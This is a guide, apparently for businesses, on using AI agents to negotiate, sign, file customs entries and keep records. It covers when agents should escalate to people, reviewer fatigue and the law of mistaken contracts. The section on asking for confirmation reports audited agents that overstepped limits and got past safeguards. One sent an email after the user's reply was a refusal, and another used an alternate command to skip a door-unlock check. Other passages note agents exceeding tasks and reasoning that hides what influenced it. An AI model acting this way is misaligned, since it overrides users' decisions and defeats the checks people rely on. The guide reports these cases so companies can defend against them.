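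When selling the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku, and when buying it, Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. But employees rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

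This market showed that users' satisfaction is poor evidence of a good bargain, so the importer should compare its agent's prices with what it paid before and with quotes from other suppliers. The traders were colleagues on friendly terms, so the results don't show how well either model would negotiate with a professional lamp exporter.

### What to check before signing

Once the price is settled, someone has to make sure that the document matches the deal. The agent can do most of this work:

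| Check | What the agent compares | A possible problem with the lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The names and registration numbers in the contract with the company register | The seller is a sister company with no assets |
| Final version | The file for signature with the draft that the head of purchasing approved | The file named "final" is an older draft |
| Attached and linked terms | Each reference in the contract with a saved copy | The quality standards in Schedule 2 are missing |
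| Price | Every price and condition with the agreed offer | The $24 price applies only above 2,500 lamps a month |
| Duration and renewal | Start, end and notice dates with the approved draft | The contract renews unless the importer objects |
| Liability | Caps and exclusions with the importer's insurance | The supplier's liability stops at the price of one shipment, which wouldn't cover a recall |
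| Governing law | The clauses on law and disputes with company policy | The importer would have to sue in the supplier's home city |

If a contract links to terms on a web page, the supplier can change that page after both sides have signed. The agent should save a dated copy of the page and report phrases such as "as updated from time to time", which may let the supplier change part of the contract later.

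A governing-law clause that chooses New York law doesn't usually exclude the CISG, because the convention is part of US law and so applies in New York. If the importer wants New York's ordinary sales rules, the contract has to exclude the CISG expressly.

Finally, the agent should compare the whole text with the approved draft, word by word. It shouldn't rely on the supplier's tracked changes, since anyone can switch tracking off before making an edit.

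### A late change to the lamp contract

The head of purchasing likes the supplier's earlier offer of 2,000 lamps a month for a year at $24 each, but wants to be able to end the contract early. On January 12, 2027, the head approves a draft that runs from February 1, 2027, to January 31, 2028. It contains this sentence: "During the initial term, either party may end this agreement on 30 days' notice."

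On January 20, the supplier returns the file with the message "Final version for signature, just tidied up the formatting." The agent compares the two texts and finds that the notice period is now 60 days. A new clause on the last page renews the agreement for another 12 months unless one party objects at least 60 days before the initial term ends.

Under the longer notice period, the importer would have to take about two more monthly shipments, worth $96,000, before leaving the contract. The approved draft required one, worth $48,000.

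The renewal could cost far more, because the right to leave applies only "during the initial term". That phrase was harmless in the approved draft, which had no second term. With the new clause, an importer that misses the December 2, 2027, deadline has to buy lamps for another full year, at a cost of $576,000. A comparison tool would mark the new clause and the change from 30 to 60, but it wouldn't mark "initial term", because the supplier didn't change those words. The agent therefore has to reread the unchanged clauses that depend on the changed ones.

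The agent can't sign this contract because its mandate forbids automatic renewals and minimum purchases. It should send the head of purchasing both versions of each clause, with the amounts and the December deadline. It should also stop any order at the new price, because under the CISG a reply that materially changes an offer rejects it and counts as a new offer, which the importer might accept by ordering lamps under it. The agent should avoid sending even a quick "Thanks, all received" until the head has decided.

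Suppose the head accepts 60 days' notice and strikes out the renewal. The agent sends the supplier a new version, which the earlier approval does not cover. When the head approves the new file, the gateway should store its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one character does. The signing tool should refuse any file with a different fingerprint. If the importer signed the wrong version, it would probably be bound by it unless one of the legal grounds for escape covered later in this report applied.

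### The Legal Context Protocol

In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and a company called Integra Ledger launched a standard for purchases between agents that is also based on fingerprints. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the problem is that payment systems record what a buyer paid and identity systems record who acted, but neither records the terms of the deal.

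A seller that uses the protocol publishes its terms where software can find them. Before buying, an agent downloads the terms for that transaction and checks them against the fingerprint the seller quoted. If the agent goes ahead, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy to show that the text is the same. The parties can also choose the governing law and a method of resolving disputes.

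This would work well if the agent bought product photos from an online service, where agreeing and paying happen together. It works less well for the lamps, because the importer agrees to the contract in January and may not pay for the first shipment until March. A fingerprint that appears only in the payment record can't prove which terms the parties agreed to two months earlier, so the agent should also record the fingerprint with the order.

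The association says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". A matching fingerprint proves which text the parties used, but a court would still have to decide whether the agent's conduct amounted to acceptance, whose act it was, and whether a particular term is valid. If the importer and the supplier each publish their own terms, both fingerprints could match even though the parties never agreed which terms apply. The protocol also doesn't block bad purchases, so the importer's gateway still has to block them.

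The draft technical standard in Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires even less than the launch announcement suggests. A seller has to publish only a link to its terms. The fingerprint is optional, and without it the seller can replace the linked text without leaving a trace.

The Legal Context Protocol draft states in its advisory section, *Level 1*, that an agent consents to terms if it finds them and proceeds with the transaction. It bases this on UETA, E-SIGN and the EU's eIDAS regulation, but this goes further than those laws do. They stop a court from rejecting a contract or signature just because it is electronic, but they don't make finding a document the same as agreeing to it. The claim may still hold in many cases, because a log showing that the agent downloaded the terms is strong evidence of notice. A company whose agent reads a supplier's terms will probably have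 trouble denying that it knew them.

### Whose signature it is

Signing a document adopts it but doesn't prove that the signer read it. US law defines an electronic signature broadly, as a sound, symbol or process that "a person" adopts "with the intent to sign the record". Both UETA and E-SIGN count companies as persons, so the lamp importer can sign in its own name. UETA's comments explain that when machines make a contract, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. If the gateway signs an order with the company's digital key under a valid mandate, that should count as the company's signature.

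The definition can cover signatures that nobody planned. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English court held that a lawyer had signed an agreement about land because his email program had automatically added his name and contact details at the bottom. If an importer copies its head of purchasing's email footer into its agent's account, the agent's emails could also count as signed. The agent's footer should instead carry the disclosure notice described earlier.

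Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, only a natural person (a human being) can create an electronic signature. A company or other legal person creates an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from it and hasn't been changed since. Both have a "qualified" form, which requires a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device for protecting the key. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document is intact and came from the company, but eIDAS doesn't make it equivalent to a signature.

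### A company seal for the agent

When the importer's German subsidiary lets an agent send purchase orders, a company seal is less misleading than an employee's signature. If the agent used the purchasing manager's signature, each order would suggest that the manager had personally adopted it, even if the manager had never seen it. Giving the agent the signing key could also undermine the signature itself. Under eIDAS, an advanced or qualified signature must use a key that the signer can keep under their "sole control", and a manager who hands the key to an agent gives up that control. For a company's seal, eIDAS requires only that the company control the key.

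A seal is also easier to manage. It stays valid when the manager leaves, and the subsidiary can have one seal for the agent's orders and another for documents that people issue. If something goes wrong with the agent, the subsidiary can revoke the agent's seal without stopping anyone else's work.

The main objection is that a seal proves where a document came from but not whether the company meant to be bound by it. A company might also seal a price list, a draft or a delivery note. This matters little for a lamp order, because German law requires no particular form for an ordinary sale, and a sealed document that reads "We order 2,000 lamps" is clear enough. The subsidiary and its supplier can remove the remaining doubt by agreeing in their framework contract that an order with this seal binds the subsidiary up to a stated amount.

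A company seal isn't enough where the law or the other side requires a person's signature. For example, if the subsidiary hires a warehouse worker for six months, German law generally requires a written and signed agreement on the end date. The signature can be handwritten or a qualified electronic signature. Without a valid signature, the worker has a permanent job. Banks and large customers may also insist on the signatures of named directors. The agent can prepare these documents, but the people named in them have to sign.

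## Decide when to stop and ask a person

An agent that isn't authorized to sign a document has to hand it to someone who is. Deciding whether to ask is harder when the agent is allowed to go ahead, for example when an order is within its limit but the part number looks wrong. Asking about everything slows the work and wears out the people who answer, but an agent that never asks will eventually send something false.

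### Missing authority and uncertain facts

Escalation means stopping before acting and passing the decision to a person with the authority to make it. An agent should escalate if it lacks the authority to take an action, even when the action is very likely to turn out well. If it has the authority but is unsure of the facts, it should weigh the trouble of asking against the harm a mistake could do.

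If the supplier offers lamps at $24 each in return for a year's commitment, which the importer's mandate forbids, the agent has to stop and ask, even if it has good reason to think the head of purchasing would accept. The head of purchasing may know something the agent doesn't, such as a plan to change suppliers in June. And if the agent could exceed a $60,000 limit whenever it was confident of approval, the importer couldn't rely on that limit to control spending.

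Agency law sometimes lets an agent act without permission in an emergency. For example, a ship's captain who couldn't reach the owner of a rotting cargo could sometimes sell it. But this exception applies only when the agent can't reach the principal, and a company can usually be reached by phone. The importer can also authorize narrow emergency actions in advance, such as paying up to $500 for storage.

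Uncertainty about the facts is different. Suppose the importer later lets the agent file routine customs entries itself, and the agent isn't sure whether a lamp counts as metal. Stopping for every small doubt would make the permission useless, so the agent needs a way to decide which doubts are worth asking about.

### The cost rule

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the entry is wrong
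- q, the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects the error
- L, the loss the importer can't recover if a wrong entry goes out
- c, the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the importer pays c, and it still loses L when the entry is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, which has a probability of p × (1 − q). Asking is therefore cheaper when

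c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

**p × q × L > c**

Suppose a wrong tariff code would cost the importer the $6,000 maximum penalty for negligence from the customs example, plus $400 for a broker to correct the entry. L is then $6,400. It excludes the $3,000 of unpaid duty because the importer owed that anyway. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and asking costs $20, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 20 ÷ (0.8 × 6,400), or about 0.4%.

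The threshold is this low partly because it assumes the worst-case loss of $6,400. CBP often accepts less than the maximum penalty, and it doesn't find every error. If the average loss were $640, the threshold would be 3.9%. Delay also raises the threshold. If the lamps are already in port and waiting a day for an answer adds $150 in storage, c becomes $170 and the threshold for a $6,400 loss is 3.3%.

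*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea of stopping to ask a person to a 1970 rule by Chow for when a classifier should decline to answer, and to later work that also accounts for the human expert's errors. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the more general rule that an agent should ask a question only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant built on this principle. The assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked.

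The simple rule holds only if a reviewer never changes a right entry to a wrong one. If the lamp reviewer did that once in 200 entries, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to about 1%. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a person answers a robot's question correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 82% likely to be right. With a penalty of 6 units, it should ask only when that likelihood is below 24%, and with a penalty of 10 units it should never ask. So an instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" can't suit both a $50 order of light bulbs and a customs entry.

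### When the agent's confidence is wrong

To apply the rule, the agent needs a good estimate of p, and models are often far too confident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted they would succeed at 77% of their tasks but succeeded at only 22%. Suppose the lamp agent estimates a 0.2% chance of error when the true chance is 2%. It files without asking, although a $20 question would have saved the importer $102 on average.

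*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same bias in three methods of getting a confidence score from a model. The scores were still useful for ranking cases from doubtful to safe, so a company can use them once it has converted them into real error rates. To do this, it groups past entries with known correct answers by the agent's stated confidence and counts the mistakes in each group. If 3 of the 100 entries marked "99.9% sure" were wrong, the agent should use 3% for p.

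To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.4%, the importer would need to see it get about 750 independent test cases right without a mistake. Fields from the same document aren't independent, since a blurred scan can spoil several at once. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found that this clustering roughly halved the effective sample size. With the same degree of clustering, the importer would need about 1,500 fields.

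Results on invoices suggest that combining several checks works much better than asking a model how sure it is. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to accept as many fields as possible without review while keeping the error rate among those fields to 10% or less. Using the models' own confidence, they could accept 0.1% to 7.0% of fields. Adding checks on the image quality, the value's position on the page, its format and whether a second model agreed raised this to 49% to 72%. Asking the same model five times worked less well than these checks because it often made the same mistake every time.

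An error rate of 10% is still far too high for the lamp entry. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) comes closer, with 99.1% accuracy for the invoice fields in the highest confidence band. The remaining 0.9% error rate is more than twice the threshold for a $6,400 loss but acceptable for a $640 one. Both results concern reading what is on the page, so neither measures whether an agent can tell when it has chosen the wrong tariff code.

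Training may help an agent recognize when it is likely to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent's confidence scores on the outcomes of its past attempts, and the scores then gave reliable early warning of failure in several test environments. Importers should still test such an agent on their own past customs entries before trusting its scores.

### Errors that repeat

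The calculation so far treats each entry as a separate risk, but the agent will probably use the same tariff code for every shipment of the same lamp. With twelve shipments a year, a wrong code could cost $76,800 instead of $6,400, and the threshold falls to about 0.03%. Hardly any agent could justify that much confidence, so the agent should ask a person about each new product once and reuse the answer.

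The difference is greater for a broker that files 10,000 entries a day. Suppose each entry has a 0.2% chance of a $6,400 error. If the errors are independent, about 20 entries a day will be wrong, at a cost of up to $128,000. If they all have one cause, such as a software update that swaps two price fields, there is a 0.2% chance that all 10,000 are wrong, at a cost of up to $64 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, at most $12.80 per entry, which doesn't justify a $20 question about any single entry. But when the errors share a cause, one question could prevent the whole loss.

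The agent should therefore group its questions by cause. If a supplier starts using a new invoice form, for example, the agent can ask once whether the figure in box 7 is the price before or after the discount, even if 200 invoices depend on the answer.

### How much a reviewer can do

If an agent handles 10,000 documents a day and escalates 2% of them, people have to review 200. At five minutes each, that takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two people can do in a day. If the agent escalated half of its documents, the company would need about 60 reviewers.

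When there are more questions than time, reviewers should generally start with those that offer the largest expected saving per minute, though delay complicates the order. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled purchasing agents that share one manager. An agent whose instructions lack a specification can search old orders, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it has other work to do, it can be better off asking early, because the manager can answer while it works. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

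Across 864 simulated cases, the method cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. This result assumes that the manager's answers are always correct, but in practice, people who get too many requests stop reading them.

#### Approval fatigue

The best data on how carefully people review an agent's requests comes from coding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

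An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that this is better than constantly asking a person for approval, but points out that it still misses 11%. The figures come from a company explaining a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A customs broker, who could lose their licence, would presumably be more careful.

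Even so, the importer should measure q rather than assume it is 0.8. The threshold for asking would rise from 0.4% to 2.3% if the lamp reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, and to 6.3% if the reviewer caught only 5%. The agent should then ask less often because each review catches so few errors, but the importer would do better to improve the review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that a person may pay more attention to one question about a whole order than to ten about its separate steps.

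Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that commercial agents rely so heavily on users' approval that users are at high risk of fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. Managers can misread such approvals as trust, so the importer shouldn't raise the agent's limit just because the head of purchasing approved the last 50 requests.

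Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant sometimes went beyond its task, such as by trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these extra actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about.

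Those approvals weren't all mistakes, since a user is entitled to buy a lounge pass and the money wasn't real. In a company, the person who clicks "approve" may not have the authority to make the purchase, so the gateway has to check the approver's authority as well as the agent's.

### Flagged cases and random samples

Reviewers can check the documents that the agent flags as doubtful or a random sample of all documents. Suppose 50 of 10,000 documents are wrong, and the agent flags 200, including 30 of the wrong ones. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will find 24 by checking the flagged documents, but about one by checking 200 at random.

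Reviewing flagged documents is much better at removing errors, but reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged documents to find any of the 20 wrong ones that the agent considered safe. Suppose a supplier's new form causes mistakes in 5% of the unflagged documents. If the same reviewers check 40 of these a day, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day. That adds three hours and twenty minutes of work a day, which is worthwhile because the error could otherwise repeat for months.

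In a check of this kind in Gurram's study, three people examined fields that the software had accepted without review and found 1.3% of them wrong, well below the 10% limit. The study didn't compare random sampling with flagged review, so the case for using both is based on the arithmetic.

The company can measure q by adding documents with known errors to the reviewers' queue, using copies that nobody can file. If reviewers catch six out of ten errors, q is 0.6. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting three measures together, namely the share of documents sent to review, the serious errors left in the other documents, and the reviewers' workload. An agent that accepts only its ten easiest documents and sends the rest to review can make no errors and still save almost no work.

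### How agents ask, and what they do with the answer

*Fara-1.5*, published in June 2026, describes training an agent to treat missing information and missing permission separately. If the user asks for a flight and permits the purchase but gives no dates, the agent should ask for the dates and then buy the ticket without asking again. If the user gives every detail but no permission, the agent should fill in the form and ask before submitting it. The developers removed training examples in which the agent took an irreversible step without approval. These behaviors are training goals, so a company should test how often its own agent meets them.

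Permission given this early can also cover too much. A traveller who permits the purchase before choosing dates may never see the final price. If the importer lets its agent file customs entries, the permission should cover only products whose tariff codes and origins someone has already confirmed.

Asking improves accuracy when the request is unclear. In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) had an agent compare each request with a schema, mark every field as clear, ambiguous or missing, and send one question for each unresolved field. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet was right 35% of the time when it guessed, 44% when it could ask in its own words, and 52% when it asked using the schema. On flight bookings that left out the choice of airline, the figures were 0%, 67% and 72%.

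The researchers then hid the list of possible answers from the agent. Accuracy on the general questions fell to 35%, close to guessing, but accuracy on the flight bookings stayed at 72%. An agent can notice that nobody named an airline without knowing which airlines exist, but it may need to see both meanings of a question to notice that there are two. For the lamps, a missing country of origin is easy to notice, but the agent may not realise that the tariff code is in doubt unless it sees the "of metal" and "other" codes together. The person answering was simulated and always right, and each test ran only once, so real gains would probably be smaller.

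Agents also seem to ask more when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users let it run without approvals more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Supervising an agent by interrupting it works well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but badly for a purchase order, which the supplier may accept before anyone notices a problem.

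Asking for confirmation doesn't protect the user if the agent ignores the answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) audited 402 skills of the kind used in SkillSafetyBench in *No Attack Required*, making ordinary requests and checking whether the agent broke the skill's own safety rules. One skill required a "yes" before sending email. The agent asked for the subject and text, showed a summary and asked for confirmation. The reply was "I'm not going to generate that content," but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already confirmed by supplying the text.

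Another skill required confirmation before unlocking a door. Its program waited for a typed reply that the agent couldn't give, then treated the missing reply as a yes. The agent used the skill's second command, which skipped the check.

Li and colleagues found at least one violation in 120 of the skills (29.9%). They tried up to 50 rounds of requests on each skill to find a failure, so this percentage doesn't measure how often agents ignore safety rules. More usefully, they found that many rules used words such as "confirm" without defining them. A second model had rated every safety rule in 46 of the 120 skills as well written, so reading the rules wasn't enough to find the problem.

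For the lamp importer, "confirmed" should mean that a named person selected "approve" in the approval system after seeing the final version. Supplying the quantity doesn't count, and neither does a claim of approval in an email. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so a refusal should block the result as well as the command. If the head of purchasing rejects an order, the gateway should also stop the agent from placing it through the supplier's website.

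### What a good request contains

The wording of an approval request can change a person's decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor "report.csv", which contained the full invoice rows. The recipient was approved and the file name looked harmless, so the request didn't show that it broke the user's instructions.

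| What the volunteers saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

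Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, since the estimated difference ranged from about 20 percentage points better to 4 worse. Overall, the share of forbidden requests that people caught rose from 45% to 76%, which is close to the 80% assumed for the lamp reviewer. But half of the requests in the experiment were bad, and people will probably be less alert in a company where one in 200 is bad.

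For the lamps' tariff code, the agent's request to the customs broker might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Choose the tariff code for the 2,000 table lamps in order 1043 |
| Possible readings | "Of metal", with a duty of 10%, or "other", with a duty of 4% |
| Evidence | The steel stem supports the other parts (technical file, page 7). Glass makes up 60% of the weight (bill of materials). The agent found no ruling on a similar lamp |
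| Consequences | The duty is $5,000 or $2,000. Choosing 4% wrongly could add a penalty of up to $6,000. Later shipments will use the same code |
| Deadline | Monday, February 22, 2027. The ship is due on March 1 |
| If nobody answers | The agent asks the broker's deputy, then the head of purchasing. It doesn't file the entry |

Each piece of evidence should link to the page it came from. The facts about the action should come from the gateway's records, as in Hossain and colleagues' design, because an agent that has misunderstood a file will also describe it wrongly. The form shouldn't preselect either code, and it should let the broker ask for more information. If the agent recommends a code, the broker should see the evidence before the recommendation.

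### A deadline with no reply

Suppose the lamps land on March 1. By March 15, the agent has finished a draft with two possible codes, but nobody has answered its question about which one to use. The importer normally has 15 calendar days after landing to file the entry, so the deadline is March 16. After that, the lamps can go to a warehouse for unclaimed goods at the importer's expense.

If nobody answers a request before it expires, the approval system should record it as "not approved". The broker may be ill, the request may be in a spam folder, or the head of purchasing may still be thinking about it. If the agent treated silence as approval, a dishonest employee could get anything approved by asking while the approver was on a plane. This could also weaken the importer's legal position, since a court may treat repeated inaction as permission.

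The importer's current mandate doesn't allow the agent to file customs entries, so the agent can't file this one even if the deadline passes. It should call or message every contact on the list and send the draft to the broker's office, where another licensed broker may have authority to file it. If no one has replied by March 16, the importer pays for the warehouse. That expense results from the importer's own arrangements, and the agent has no right to risk a false declaration in the importer's name to avoid it.

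If the importer has already authorised the agent to file and only the code is in doubt, the agent can use the cost rule to decide how long to wait for an answer. If there is a 20% chance that the agent's preferred code is wrong, an answer saves $1,024 on average. With storage at $150 a day and $20 for the reviewer's time, it is worth waiting up to six days, provided the deadline is later than that.

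The importer can also write a fallback into the mandate. For example, if the broker hasn't replied by noon on the day before the deadline, the agent files under the code best supported by the evidence, pays the duty and marks the entry for review. The agent's authority to file then comes from the mandate rather than from the broker's silence. The importer should use such fallbacks sparingly, because its own records will show that it filed while a question was open, and a court could treat that as negligence, as in the Optrex case.

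The agent can use a fallback for the tariff code because the evidence supports a choice. If it has no evidence of the country of origin, it can't use a fallback, and the entry has to wait, even past the deadline, until someone finds out where the lamps were made.

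## Keep records and correct a document that was wrong

Even an agent that asks a person at the right moments will sometimes send a wrong document. The importer then has to find out what happened, perhaps months later, and correct the document before a deadline passes. The finished form won't show how the agent chose its entries, so the importer needs records made when the agent filled it in.

### What to keep

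The importer should keep these records for every document the agent submits:

| Record | Example from the lamps | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | The contract, invoice and technical file as they arrived | Whether the agent misread a page or the page was wrong |
| The exact version signed or filed | The file and its fingerprint | What the importer declared or agreed to |
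| The mandate in force | The version that applied that day | Whether the agent had permission |
| Model and settings | The model's version, instructions and tools | Whether an update caused the error |
| The source of each field | The working record, including the rejected "VN" | Why the entry says China |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what was on their screen | Whether the broker saw both tariff codes |
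| Receipts | CBP's acceptance message and the supplier's order confirmation | When the document took effect |

The gateway should write these records to a store where the agent can't edit or delete anything. The AI provider's logs are a poor substitute, because the provider may delete them within weeks.

The law sets minimum periods for many of these papers:

| Papers | Minimum period |
|---|---|
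| US customs entries | Five years from the date of entry |
| Packing lists for US entries | 60 days after the release period ends |
| EU customs declarations | Three years, usually from the end of the year |
| German invoices | Eight years from the end of the year |
| German business letters, including orders | Six years from the end of the year |
| British VAT records | Usually six years |

The US periods come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Record retention period*, which makes a few other exceptions. The importer should treat the agent's working record as part of the customs entry and keep it for five years. The government usually has to sue within five years of a negligent violation, but for fraud the five years start when it discovers the violation. Under US sales contracts, a buyer or seller generally has to sue within four years of a breach, so the importer should keep its orders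 at least that long.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose an auditor asks why an old entry gives Vietnam as the lamps' origin. The importer could ask the model, but the model has no record of how it produced the entry, so it would write a new explanation to fit the documents it is shown. The explanation might be that the lamps were assembled in Vietnam, even though the model had copied the country from the supplier's address.

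Reasoning that the model wrote while filling in the form is better evidence, but it can also leave out what influenced the entries. In 2025, Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

The importer can learn more from an experiment. If it saved the documents and settings and the same model is still available, it can run the task twenty times as before and twenty times without the supplier's address. If "VN" appears in most of the first runs and few of the second, the address was probably the cause.

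### Correcting a contract

Suppose the agent orders 20,000 lamps instead of 2,000, and the order legally counts as the importer's. The importer should phone the supplier first, because a supplier that hasn't yet bought the glass for the lamps may agree to change the order. The importer should then confirm any change in writing, quoting the original order number. If the supplier refuses, the importer needs a legal ground for getting out of the contract.

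#### Article 8 of the model law

Under article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, the supplier can't rely on the order if both of these conditions are met:

- the importer could not reasonably have expected the order
- the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the importer didn't expect it

Countries that adopt the model law can leave the article out. According to UNCITRAL, the drafters thought that existing law could deal with unexpected results and that a special rule might interfere with it, but that some countries might still find one useful.

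The first condition depends on what a company in the importer's position could have expected. During the drafting, an action was described as unexpected if the party, had it known of the action, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. An order for ten times too many lamps fits that description, unlike an order for 2,100. But if the importer's tests had shown the agent adding zeros, the supplier could argue that the importer should have expected the error.

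The second condition depends on what information the supplier had. If the importer has bought 2,000 lamps a month for two years and has told suppliers that orders above $60,000 need confirmation, the supplier should have suspected an error. A supplier dealing with a new customer may have no reason to suspect one, and the importer then could not use article 8, however badly its agent had malfunctioned.

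The article covers faulty programming and interference by outsiders, so it could apply to an order caused by prompt injection. It doesn't cover a person's typing error, so if a warehouse clerk typed 20,000 into the request, the importer would have to rely on other law.

#### Section 10 of UETA

Most US states have a rule on errors in section 10 of UETA, the state law on electronic transactions. West Virginia's version, *Effect of change or error*, first covers companies that have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one company follows the procedure, that company can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. UETA's official comment gives the example of a buyer's system that turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000.

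For instance, the importer and supplier might agree that the supplier's system will ask for confirmation of any order above 5,000 lamps. If the system accepts an order for 20,000 without asking, the importer can get out of the order, provided the importer followed its own part of the procedure.

Section 10 also protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. To be protected, the individual must promptly notify the other side after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

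The importer can't use this protection for the lamp order, because its software made the error. But if the supplier's salesperson types $2.50 instead of $25 in a chat with the importer's agent, and the agent accepts at once, the salesperson may be able to undo the deal. It is unclear from the statute whether the protection covers an employee acting for a company. The agent should therefore repeat the price and quantity and ask the person to confirm them before it accepts.

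Other errors fall under the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* also lets a court grant relief when two electronic agents make a contract through an "electronic mistake", but it belongs to a statute on software licences and similar deals, so it wouldn't cover a sale of lamps.

#### The ordinary law of mistake

US courts can release a party from a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect on the deal and wasn't a risk that party had to bear. The other party must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

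English law is stricter, because the mistake must be about a term of the contract and the other party must have known of it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The seller had to know that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats, not just that he thought the oats were old.

The number of lamps is clearly a term, so the importer's main difficulty would be proving what the supplier knew. An internal message from the supplier's sales manager joking about the size of the order would be very useful evidence. The test is harder to apply if the supplier's software accepted the order and nobody there read it.

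#### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with that problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its program set prices using data from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program, which then lost its data and stopped placing orders. By April 19, few orders were left on the exchange.

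B2C2, another trader, used software written mostly by its director, Maxime Boonen. The software needed a starting price to keep running, so Boonen had given it a fallback price for when the market was nearly empty. The software would then sell one ether for 10 bitcoin, although the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because so few orders remained, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

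Boonen saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake.

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They held that the customers hadn't been mistaken about a contract term, because both sides' programs had set the prices as designed. The customers' only mistake was assuming that the exchange would work properly.

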